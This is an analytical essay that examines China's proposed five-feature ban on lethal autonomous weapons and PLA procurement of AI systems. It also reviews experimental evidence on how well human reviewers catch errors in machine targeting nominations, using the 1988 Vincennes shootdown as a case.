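Both readings treat the two loitering munitions the same. This is odd, because a person can stop only one of them, and China mostly seems to mean the ability to stop a weapon when it talks about human control. A more useful rule, which China hasn't proposed, would ban any lethal autonomous weapon that had at least one of the other features. It would ban the munition without a data link and allow the gun and the munition with recall.

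### All five features or any one?

The argument for treating one feature as enough is that the words "not limited to" could make the list a set of warning signs.

China probably meant to ban only weapons that have all five characteristics together. It proposed its legal ban for weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Lethality is one of the five, and the paper is about weapons with a lethal payload, so if lethality alone were enough for a ban, no autonomous weapon would be acceptable. Yet the paper sets conditions for acceptable autonomous weapons, which China would hardly have done if none could qualify.

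The third reason is that China answered the question at the meeting itself. Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, reports that on 25 July 2022 Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China insisted that the five features must be taken together, so it saw no problem with including lethality. This is Acheson's paraphrase, not a transcript, but it agrees with the written text.

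China's answer doesn't resolve Canada's objection. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, each added requirement narrows the ban, and a weapon without a lethal payload isn't covered even if it has the other four features.

China seems to have kept its criteria narrow deliberately. In the same working paper, it argues that a weapon with autonomous functions at some links of the killing chain won't necessarily have indiscriminate effects, so general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. This is a reasonable argument against banning all autonomy, since an autonomous air-defence gun may save a ship's crew, but it doesn't explain why a ban shouldn't cover a weapon that nobody can stop.

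### What would the ban add to existing law?

The ban would cover only weapons with all five features, and one of those features is indiscriminate killing. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would not outlaw the use of any weapon that is lawful to use now.

Existing law also prohibits more than China's wording does. A munition that looks for tanks takes account of its target, so it wouldn't count as killing regardless of target even if it often mistook tractors for tanks. Under humanitarian law, however, an attack can also be indiscriminate because nobody can limit its effects. ICRC (2026) welcomed a paragraph in the GGE Chair's August draft that prohibited using LAWS whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC, this provision, together with requirements such as predictability and traceability,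 puts the existing prohibition into practice for autonomous weapons. A commander who sent an unreliable tank-hunting munition into a farming district might well breach that paragraph without breaching China's ban.

A new protocol could still stop a state from selling a weapon that it promises not to fire, if it copied the blinding-laser protocol's ban on transfer. A specific ban might also be easier to teach and enforce than a general principle. But these benefits depend on someone wanting the weapon. It would kill anyone it encountered, fail to respond to its own side's orders to stop and develop abilities nobody expected, so it would be about as dangerous to the army that launched it as to the enemy.

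A designer who did want something close to the banned weapon could avoid the ban by adding a stop function, but this might change little. Suppose each of the swarm's 40 drones strikes once during a ten-minute attack, an average of one strike every 15 seconds. The commander can recall the swarm at any time, but she may learn that a drone has misidentified a vehicle only when the drone strikes. By then other drones are already diving. If she suspects that one of the 40 targets is a bus, her only option is to abandon the whole attack, which she may be reluctant to do on a suspicion.

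The function might also fail when she needs it. If the enemy jams the radio link, she can't recall the swarm, and if it carries on, it is temporarily the same as the munition without a data link. China's paper doesn't specify whether "no way to terminate" describes the weapon's design or its situation at the time. Under the "all five" reading, the swarm wouldn't be forbidden in either case, because it is still searching for armoured vehicles and so isn't killing regardless of target.

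### Mako's argument

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, makes the main published case against the Chinese criteria in the Lieber Institute commentary of March 2026. He starts from the requirement that a weapon have all five features to be forbidden, which he calls "a remarkably narrow line". That would permit a wide range of new autonomous systems and leave plenty of room for supervised autonomy, with a human only on the loop.

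Mako thinks this is convenient for China, which is developing many of the capabilities its ban would allow. He also argues that using the permitted weapons could still be unlawful in practice. A supervised weapon may fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to assess proportionality, especially in cluttered surroundings where its behaviour is hard to predict. A high degree of autonomy, even if it falls short of full autonomy, also makes it harder to establish who should be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

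Outsiders can't easily check any of this. As Mako points out, China is a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, and so has to review the legality of new weapons. But it reveals very little about how it conducts these reviews.

The first part of the argument is hard to dispute, since all four weapons in the table escape the ban and at least three of them have considerable autonomy. Mako's claim about China's motives is less secure. He doesn't name any of the capabilities he says China is developing, and a government might choose a narrow ban because it expects a broader one to fail. *China's position on autonomous weapons* also calls the five-feature definition "somewhat narrow", but adds that Chinese delegates told interviewers they didn't consider it narrow, though they would presumably say so in any case.

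#### Conditions for the acceptable class

The best reply to Mako is that a weapon outside the proposed ban must still meet China's separate conditions to be acceptable, including suspension at any time and compliance with humanitarian law. A supervised weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants would fail the humanitarian law condition, so Mako's examples of unlawful weapons wouldn't be acceptable to China either.

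If binding, some of these conditions would be stricter than what many other states want. The criteria would forbid the munition without a data link because nobody can suspend it. They would allow the gun as long as its operator could turn it off, and the swarm only if its recall worked reliably.

This reply exposes a gap in China's proposal, which was meant to sort autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The munition without a data link fits neither category. It doesn't kill indiscriminately or evolve, so it isn't unacceptable, but people can't suspend it at any time, so it isn't acceptable either. A sympathetic reader could conclude that states must add a data link before they use it, but a government that already owns such munitions could conclude that anything outside the ban is allowed.

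China's paper doesn't settle the matter, but its other provisions favour the government. Each country would choose its own measures, so no other state could insist on the data link. China later asked for deactivation only "as needed", which weakened the condition further. The conditions for acceptable weapons show that China doesn't ignore everything outside the ban, but they do little to rebut the charge that its proposal would leave states free to do what they like.

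#### Do other military powers want the same freedom?

Mako himself compares China's secrecy with that of other major powers, which also want to keep their options open and disclose little about the autonomous weapons they are building. Their positions in Geneva support his comparison.

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered this too weak. According to the United Nations transcript, on the night the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye recorded its understanding that the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits a person has authorised beforehand. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, lists India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States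 among the states that shared China's wish to keep the word "lethal" in the text.

In 2022 the United States and several allies, including the United Kingdom, offered a rival paper, CCW GGE (2022), which set out principles and good practices meant to strengthen the implementation of existing humanitarian law. Chinese scholars have criticised that approach much as Mako criticises China's. The study from Tsinghua University's CISS says the American-led group favours a relatively loose, voluntary list of rules. It also says these countries had gradually come to accept the idea of "human control", but the American position in 2026 hardly supports that claim.

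The closest comparison is a 2022 proposal from Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Acheson describes it as outlawing lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This is also a high threshold. A commander who launches the munition without a data link acts within a chain of command and has at least chosen where to send it, so her government could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

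The European ban is still wider than China's, because it covers any weapon outside all human control, while China's covers such a weapon only if it also kills indiscriminately and evolves. The seven states also wanted the GGE to commit to "appropriate human control" for the remaining weapons, whereas China would let each country choose its own measures. "Appropriate" is vague, but a shared commitment would at least let states complain when one of them breaks it.

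China's wish for flexibility is ordinary for a military power, and it would be unfair to treat it as evidence of unusual bad faith, but that doesn't make the Chinese ban any wider. China may since have accepted a broader ban. It joined the consensus on the GGE's report and told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that it welcomed the result, according to the United Nations transcript. If the adopted text kept the prohibition on LAWS whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, China has endorsed a wider prohibition than its own, though in a non-binding document.

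### What is the Chinese military buying?

A government's weapons programme could show how the government understands its own criteria, but the evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, comes from sources that are not equally reliable: official policy, articles in the military press, procurement notices and foreign analysts' interpretations.

China openly wants to "intelligentize" its forces, but it hasn't published an equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, so outsiders don't know which decisions PLA doctrine reserves for people. A general promise to keep weapons under human control doesn't resolve this, because control by either the operator of the gun or the officer who approves each target would satisfy it in some sense.

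The military press is easier to read but carries less authority. *PLA Daily* is the armed forces' official newspaper, but an article in it may express only its author's opinion. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a newsletter from an American research organisation, summarises articles on intelligent warfare that discuss countering uncrewed systems and influencing an enemy's thinking. The next issue describes a *PLA Daily* article which concludes that drones will remain difficult to counter for some time. Such articles, now four years old, show what Chinese officers worry about but don't establish whether a PLA unit needs a person's approval for each strike.

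#### Procurement notices

Procurement notices are better evidence of demand, because the PLA writes them to obtain something. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA sought decision-support systems, better sensors and algorithms that merge data from different sources, to make decisions faster and operations more precise. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the study, some requests were for decision support in tactical matters such as targeting.

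These systems resemble those in the fifth row of the table, so China's criteria probably don't restrict them. The PLA could therefore give an officer a machine-generated list and a few seconds for each name without contradicting anything China proposed in 2022.

Other notices request systems similar to the swarm. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the documents show work on aerial drone swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them independently. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a command-and-control system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for a group of uncrewed vehicles. Reuters found references to DeepSeek models in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and to Alibaba's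 Qwen in only one, according to BusinessWorld.

The word "independently" leaves open the most important question, which is whether the drones would wait for a person to approve an attack after finding a target. A command-and-control system could give a commander more power over her drones by letting her redirect them individually, or it could make most of the choices for her. A request for a system also isn't evidence that anyone delivered it, that it worked or that a combat unit received it.

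#### Displays and outside interpretations

Outsiders can learn even less about human control from weapons on display. At its parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. Observers can get some idea of range and payload from their size and shape, but not of whether the software waits for approval. The same aircraft could have one setting that waits and another that doesn't, as Patriot does.

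Foreign analysts often draw stronger conclusions. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in *The Diplomat* on PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous swarms for urban warfare, particularly in a conflict over Taiwan. The article interprets intelligentization as an effort to delegate battlefield decisions to AI and so allow strikes with minimal human oversight. The research suggests that some people connected to the PLA are exploring this, but it doesn't show that commanders have adopted it, since armed forces fund a lot of research that they never use.

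Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find that China's understanding of the relation between people and machines covers "many shades of grey", and that China has repeatedly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) while promoting a narrow understanding of what they are. This more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better than the view that China has secretly decided to remove people from the process.

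A swarm that finds, selects and attacks targets without approval would be consistent with China's 2022 position, provided that someone could suspend it and that it complied with humanitarian law. The position permits so much that procurement records could hardly contradict it, so the swarms alone don't show that China's diplomatic statements are hypocritical. For the same reason, China's adherence to its own criteria would do little to reassure anyone who wants a person to decide on each attack.

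To find a contradiction, outsiders would need to know whether the PLA's swarms can attack without approval, whether the recall command works under jamming, how long an officer has to check a nominated target, and whether the legal reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. The PLA keeps these details secret, and China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is no recent combat record to infer them from.

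## How often do people catch a machine's targeting errors?

A person with the final decision prevents a wrong attack only if she rejects the nomination behind it. A small model shows how much depends on her. Software produces *n* nominations, and a share *p* of them are wrong, meaning that the person or object isn't what the file claims. The reviewer rejects a wrong nomination with probability *d* and a right one with probability *f*. She then approves

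- *n* · *p* · (1 − *d*) wrong attacks, and
- *n* · (1 − *p*) · (1 − *f*) right ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, so *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.10. These numbers and the reviewers in the table are invented.

| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | Wrong attacks approved | Right attacks refused | Wrong share of approved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.05 | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |
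| Good | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Rejects 30% of files at random | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70 | 270 | 10.0% |

The random reviewer stops 30 wrong attacks, but only because she stops 30% of all attacks. Any attack she approves is as likely to be wrong as if nobody had reviewed it. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't establish that a reviewer can tell wrong attacks from right ones. A reviewer adds judgement only to the extent that *d* is higher than *f*.

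At 20 seconds per file, one person needs 5.6 hours to review the 1,000 nominations. At ten minutes per file, the review takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. A commander who wants the list the same day has to find more reviewers, shorten the list or accept 20-second reviews.

Faster software can cancel out good review. If *n* rises from 1,000 to 5,000, as Maven's daily capacity reportedly did, even the good reviewer lets 100 wrong attacks through, the same number as 1,000 nominations with no reviewer. (The commander also gets many more right attacks, which is why she wanted the software.)

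More accurate software lowers *p*, but it may also lower *d*. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves *p* from 0.1 to 0.05, but *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.3 because the reviewer now rarely sees a mistake. Wrong attacks would then rise from 20 to 35 per 1,000 nominations.

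### Checking a file against itself

More time doesn't raise *d* if the reviewer has no new information. An officer might see only the baker's phone records, which show that his phone travelled with a militant's. She could study them for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds and still have no reason to reject him as a target. For files like his, *d* falls to about the level of *f*, which means her review is about as accurate as rejecting targets at random.

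Some mistakes are visible in the file, such as an address that belongs to somebody else. Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong nominations contain slips like this and the other 60 resemble the baker's. A hurried reviewer might catch 27 of the slips and, by luck, 3 of the lookalikes, which gives *d* = 0.3. With unlimited time she catches all 40 slips but still only 3 lookalikes, so *d* rises only to 0.43. To do better she needs evidence the software didn't use, such as a source who knows the man or video of him opening his shop every morning.

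Reviewers miss targeting errors as much because of how the software selects people as because of inattention. The software has already discarded people who don't look like militants in its data, so the innocent people who remain on the list do look like militants in that data. A reviewer who uses the same data is therefore checking the cases where it is least useful for telling innocent people from militants.

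A reviewer also can't weigh options that are removed before she sees them. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from the familiar case, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because she gives the system's recommendation too much weight. In what it calls the "triage trap", institutions value speed and apparent certainty so highly that the workflow narrows the options before the commander knows that anyone has made a choice. The model leaves out these losses because it starts with the nominations.

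### Following wrong advice

The best-known explanation for a low *d* is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without adequate checks. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, for example by approving a strike on a crane lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software didn't flag it, such as an ambulance parked behind a real launcher.

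*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, and they had to press a button whenever they passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

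Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate, so anyone who doubted an instruction could check it elsewhere on the screen. The students still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. In the model's terms, *d* was about 0.35. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid didn't announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events.

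They did this even though they guessed, on average, that the aid's instructions were right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Probably the joystick took most of their attention and following the aid was the easiest way to deal with everything else. People can follow a wrong instruction because they don't check it, because they check and then discount what they find, or because they look at the contrary evidence without taking it in.

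The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. The aided students got about 11 more events right where the aid worked properly and about six fewer where it failed. Such an aid may be worth using if every event matters equally, but it might not be in targeting, because finding 11 more launchers doesn't make up for killing six families.

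#### Would professionals or a second person do better?

Professional pilots made such mistakes too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to cockpits with computer displays fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into both kinds of error. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance didn't significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and perhaps careful people feel more accountable.

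Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. So an officer who says after a bad strike that she checked the video may be sincere but mistaken.

Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events that it didn't flag. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of wrong nominations would together catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, if their errors were independent. The crew members' errors presumably weren't, since they had the same display and each could assume that the other was checking. In the same experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but not less likely to miss unflagged events.

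### Deciding whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task that was closer to an attack. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously.

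The robot described itself as fallible, but its advice was random, and it disagreed half the time whether or not the participant was right. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 students and in 67.3% in an online experiment with 423 American adults. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification about two-thirds of the time even when the adviser was a plain machine that gave its advice in a text box.

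The title calls this overtrust, but the participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Their confidence in what they had seen averaged about 55 out of 100, and they never found out whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who expects to be right seven times out of ten, and expects their partner to be right eight or nine times, should usually defer when they disagree. Participants in the online experiment did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, and a targeting officer could easily do the same if nobody has told her how often the software is wrong.

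Participants were somewhat more willing to stand by an initial judgement that the people were civilians than one that they were enemies. This suggests that reluctance to kill protects people a little. But participants still deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

Lethal stakes may have little effect on how readily people defer to a machine. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, people answered general-knowledge questions and then saw advice attributed to ChatGPT. When the advice contradicted their answers, they accepted it in 58% of trials, although the experimenters had made it only as accurate as earlier participants.

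### Does military training help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft with some of its features hidden and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, which they were told came from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in training, and they randomised whether the advice was correct.

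Horowitz and Kahn studied who relies on algorithms. With other characteristics held at their average, people who knew least about AI changed their answers after an algorithm's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

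These figures count every switch, including switches to the right answer, so they don't measure how often people caught an error. Participants also did little better than chance at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right out of 5, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice that is right half the time. The results are therefore more informative about attitudes to AI than about *d*.

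*What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the algorithm's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for background and ability.

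This is encouraging, and much better than the result for the students with the joystick. But an 8.3% switching rate doesn't mean that *d* is 0.917. A cadet who first mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and then heard the same mistake from the algorithm, had no reason to switch. The study doesn't count him as biased, but in a war the friendly aircraft would still be shot down. To reject wrong advice, a reviewer has to know the right answer as well as resist the advice. The cadets were also better at identifying the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians.

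The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although tested and untested advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment. The study interprets the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it probably would be in real life. Here, however, the cadets were responding to a label, and a contractor's marketing could have the same effect on them.

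It's hard to know how much of the difference comes from training. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when young people in general had used far more AI. The cadets were also more likely to study science or engineering, and under half of those invited completed the survey. The study says it can't definitively prove that training was the cause.

### Rejecting correct advice

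People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's advice even though they have good reason to think it more reliable than the alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it raises *f* in the model. The 45 right attacks that the reviewer refuses might include one on a launcher that fires on her own side the next morning.

Civilians can also die when people reject a machine's correct advice not to attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

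The same study reports that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group showed automation bias. The comparison is probably misleading, because the study seems to have included rounds in which the algorithm merely agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm's advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with such advice, close to the 516 the study counts. The advice was right in about half of the 516, or 258, and the study counts 229 of those as aversion because the cadet didn't change his answer. Most of these cadets had presumably already answered correctly.

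#### Israeli personnel and a replica system

Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers closely replicated a decision-support system that a military uses in targeting and tested the replica in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of aversion rather than automation bias, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

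One of the researchers describes what appears to be the same study in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The researcher argues that people often claim without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and repeat the claim so much that it could become conventional wisdom.

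That criticism is fair. Most of the commonly cited experiments on automation bias used students or members of the public, while this one used a large number of military personnel and a realistic interface. Its result is evidence against the claim that soldiers will accept whatever the computer tells them.

But willingness to approve differs from *d*. Suppose that distrust leads officers to reject an extra 20% of the system's nominations, whether right or wrong. They would approve fewer attacks, and so fewer wrong ones, but the share of wrong attacks among those they approve wouldn't change. Officers could distrust the system more than they distrust a human analyst and still approve most of its mistakes. The comparison between sources doesn't show how well officers tell right nominations from wrong ones.

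This also matters for the finding on explanations, because two kinds of explanation reduce aversion but only one prevents wrong attacks. The first kind lets an officer see that the software relied on a single phone record, so she can reject the baker and approve the militant, which raises *d* and lowers *f*. The second kind merely makes every recommendation look well founded, so she approves more wrong targets as well as more right ones.

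People seem especially wary of a machine's moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants who received a robot's advice often questioned whether it understood morality at all. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Some found the system useful for information but would not take its advice, and nobody described following it blindly. These are self-reports, though, and few people would say they had blindly followed a machine. An officer might also accept a computer's estimate of six civilian deaths without much thought, even while refusing its opinion on whether six is excessive.

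#### Can people simply trust the machine less?

Automation bias lowers *d* and aversion raises *f*, but general trust or distrust tends to move both rates together, so reducing one problem tends to worsen the other. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested this on more than 200 dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its advice when it was right and they had been wrong, and less likely to stand by their own diagnosis when the system was wrong. Despite their expertise, the doctors as a group barely distinguished good advice from bad, relying on incorrect advice only about a tenth of a standard deviation less than on correct advice.

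In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people classified images with advice from a simulated AI that made mistakes. The researchers expected that encouraging distrust of the wrong advice would improve performance, but it did not. Participants noticed when the advice got worse. Their trust fell and didn't return to its earlier level after the advice improved, so a reviewer who has seen a week of bad target nominations may keep rejecting good ones for some time.

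An on-screen warning that the system can make mistakes therefore probably does little to help a reviewer catch them, because it is a reason to doubt every file and doesn't indicate which ones to reject.

### Is a person with a machine better than a machine alone?

A harsher test of human review is whether it improves on the machine's own decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (Hedges' *g* = −0.23) than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

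Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, limited to generative AI such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers and found that people with AI did clearly better than people without it (*g* = 0.53). Where experiments had also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents carried out the search and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. But the analysis found the same pattern as in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of experiments.

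An armed force could easily quote the first result and leave out the second. Even if its analysts do better with the software, they may not be catching the software's mistakes. They might do better only because the software is good and they usually agree with it.

The reviewer in the second result may still be useful. In the invented example, the software alone gets 900 of 1,000 nominations right. The weak reviewer rejects 30 of the 100 wrong nominations and approves 855 of the 900 right ones, so together they get 885 right. Her review lowers accuracy, but it prevents 30 wrong attacks while blocking 45 right ones. Whether that's a good trade depends on how bad a wrong attack is compared with a missed target, and accuracy counts the two equally.

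For her to improve plain accuracy as well, the wrong nominations she stops have to outnumber the right ones she refuses:

*d* · *p* > *f* · (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.05, *d* must be above 0.45. The students with the joystick wouldn't reach that rate. The condition also gets harder to meet as the software improves. If *p* falls to 0.02 and *f* stays at 0.05, *d* would have to be above 1, which is impossible. Any reviewer who refuses one right nomination in 20 then lowers accuracy, so the reason for keeping her must be that wrong attacks do more harm than wrong refusals, or something other than accuracy.

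*AutoAnalysis* also found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. The finding is exploratory and doesn't establish cause, but it fits the case of the baker. A reviewer would add little by repeating the software's assessment of the phone records, but could investigate what the man does all day, which the software didn't assess.

### From experiments to a targeting crew

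None of these experiments measured *d* for a trained crew working through real nominations. Their results range from students following about two-thirds of an aid's wrong instructions to cadets switching to a wrong answer less than a tenth of the time. The tasks and measures also differ, so averaging the results would not give the human error rate in targeting.

A trained crew would probably do better than students. The crew knows what a launcher looks like, can ask for another picture and may have seen the software fail before. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited from online work platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on such people could understate what professionals gain. Participants in several experiments also had seconds to answer, while a planned strike might allow hours.

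Other differences suggest that people would catch fewer errors in practice than in these experiments. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and Holbrook's robot was no more accurate than chance. A military wouldn't field software that bad. If a system is wrong in one case out of 50, an analyst may approve files all morning without encountering a mistake, and the older work on highly accurate automation suggests that people stop looking for mistakes in these conditions. The NASA report comes closest to these conditions. It tested an aid that was right 94% of the time and found a low *d*.

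Experiments also rarely last long enough to tire participants. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined how fatigue affected people searching for undersea threats with software that marked possible ones. The software didn't improve detection or classification when participants were alert, but with it their detection held up as they tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, in which they mistook something harmless for a threat. A commander who asks a tired analyst how sure they are may therefore get a more confident but less useful answer.

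Long use of the software could also teach reviewers to make its mistakes. Participants in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* classified images with the help of an AI that made a consistent mistake. When the researchers took the AI away, the participants kept making that mistake and extended it to ambiguous images on which they had no advice. An analyst who has learned the job from targeting software might likewise repeat its mistakes in good faith, even when she reviews new evidence without a recommendation.

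A crew also works under orders. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, wrong attacks can follow even when the person at the screen is unbiased. An experiment on individuals can't detect this, and the study suggests testing whole teams. The Israeli personnel who hesitated over high collateral damage had no commander waiting for the next target and no comrades under fire. It isn't obvious whether these pressures would make them more or less cautious, since a soldier who fears an ambush may well approve a doubtful strike that he would refuse in a survey.

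Finally, an experimenter knows whether the aircraft in the survey was friendly and whether the gauge was in the red. A military that wants to calculate *d* from its own strikes has to find out afterwards which of the dead were the people in the files, and it may have no one on the ground to ask. If it records every man killed as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, the baker counts as a correct nomination and a correct approval, and the reviewer's measured error rate goes down.

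## What has happened in wars where people kept the final decision?

People approved mistaken attacks with a computer's help long before targeting software learned from data. The two best-documented cases come from air defence. The victims were indisputably an airliner in one and allied jets in the other, and official inquiries followed. The systems used in Gaza and Iran are closer to the ones governments now argue about, but most of the evidence on them comes from unnamed officers and officials.

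### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft by radar and produced accurate data, but it couldn't tell an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that identification was "still a matter for human judgment".

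The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data. On Crowe's account, the system never identified the aircraft as civilian, so the crew had no correct identification to override. *What is Human in Judgment?* is therefore wrong to treat the incident as a case of algorithm aversion.

Captain Will Rogers knew an unidentified aircraft had left an airfield that served both airliners and warplanes, was flying towards his ship and wasn't answering warnings. A crew member had also announced that it was an F-14 fighter, after picking up a transponder signal that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending a different signal. Crowe thought the operator might have detected another aircraft near the airfield, because his equipment kept interrogating the area he had first pointed it at until he moved it manually. Snopes maintains that no console showed the F-14 signal at all,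 so its origin is doubtful. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 identification.

Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats. About 20 to 30 seconds before he gave the order, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, as it might before an attack. It was actually climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. The crew also thought it was flying at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Rogers fired two missiles at it from nine miles away.

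Crowe found no culpable conduct on the ship and held Iran mainly responsible, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. U.S. Department of Defense papers show that the defence secretary told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. But Crowe did ask for the main screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The crew presumably had to work that out from successive altitude readings, which is easy to get wrong in 20 seconds. He also wanted the vital data in one place, so that the captain wouldn't have to shift his attention between displays.

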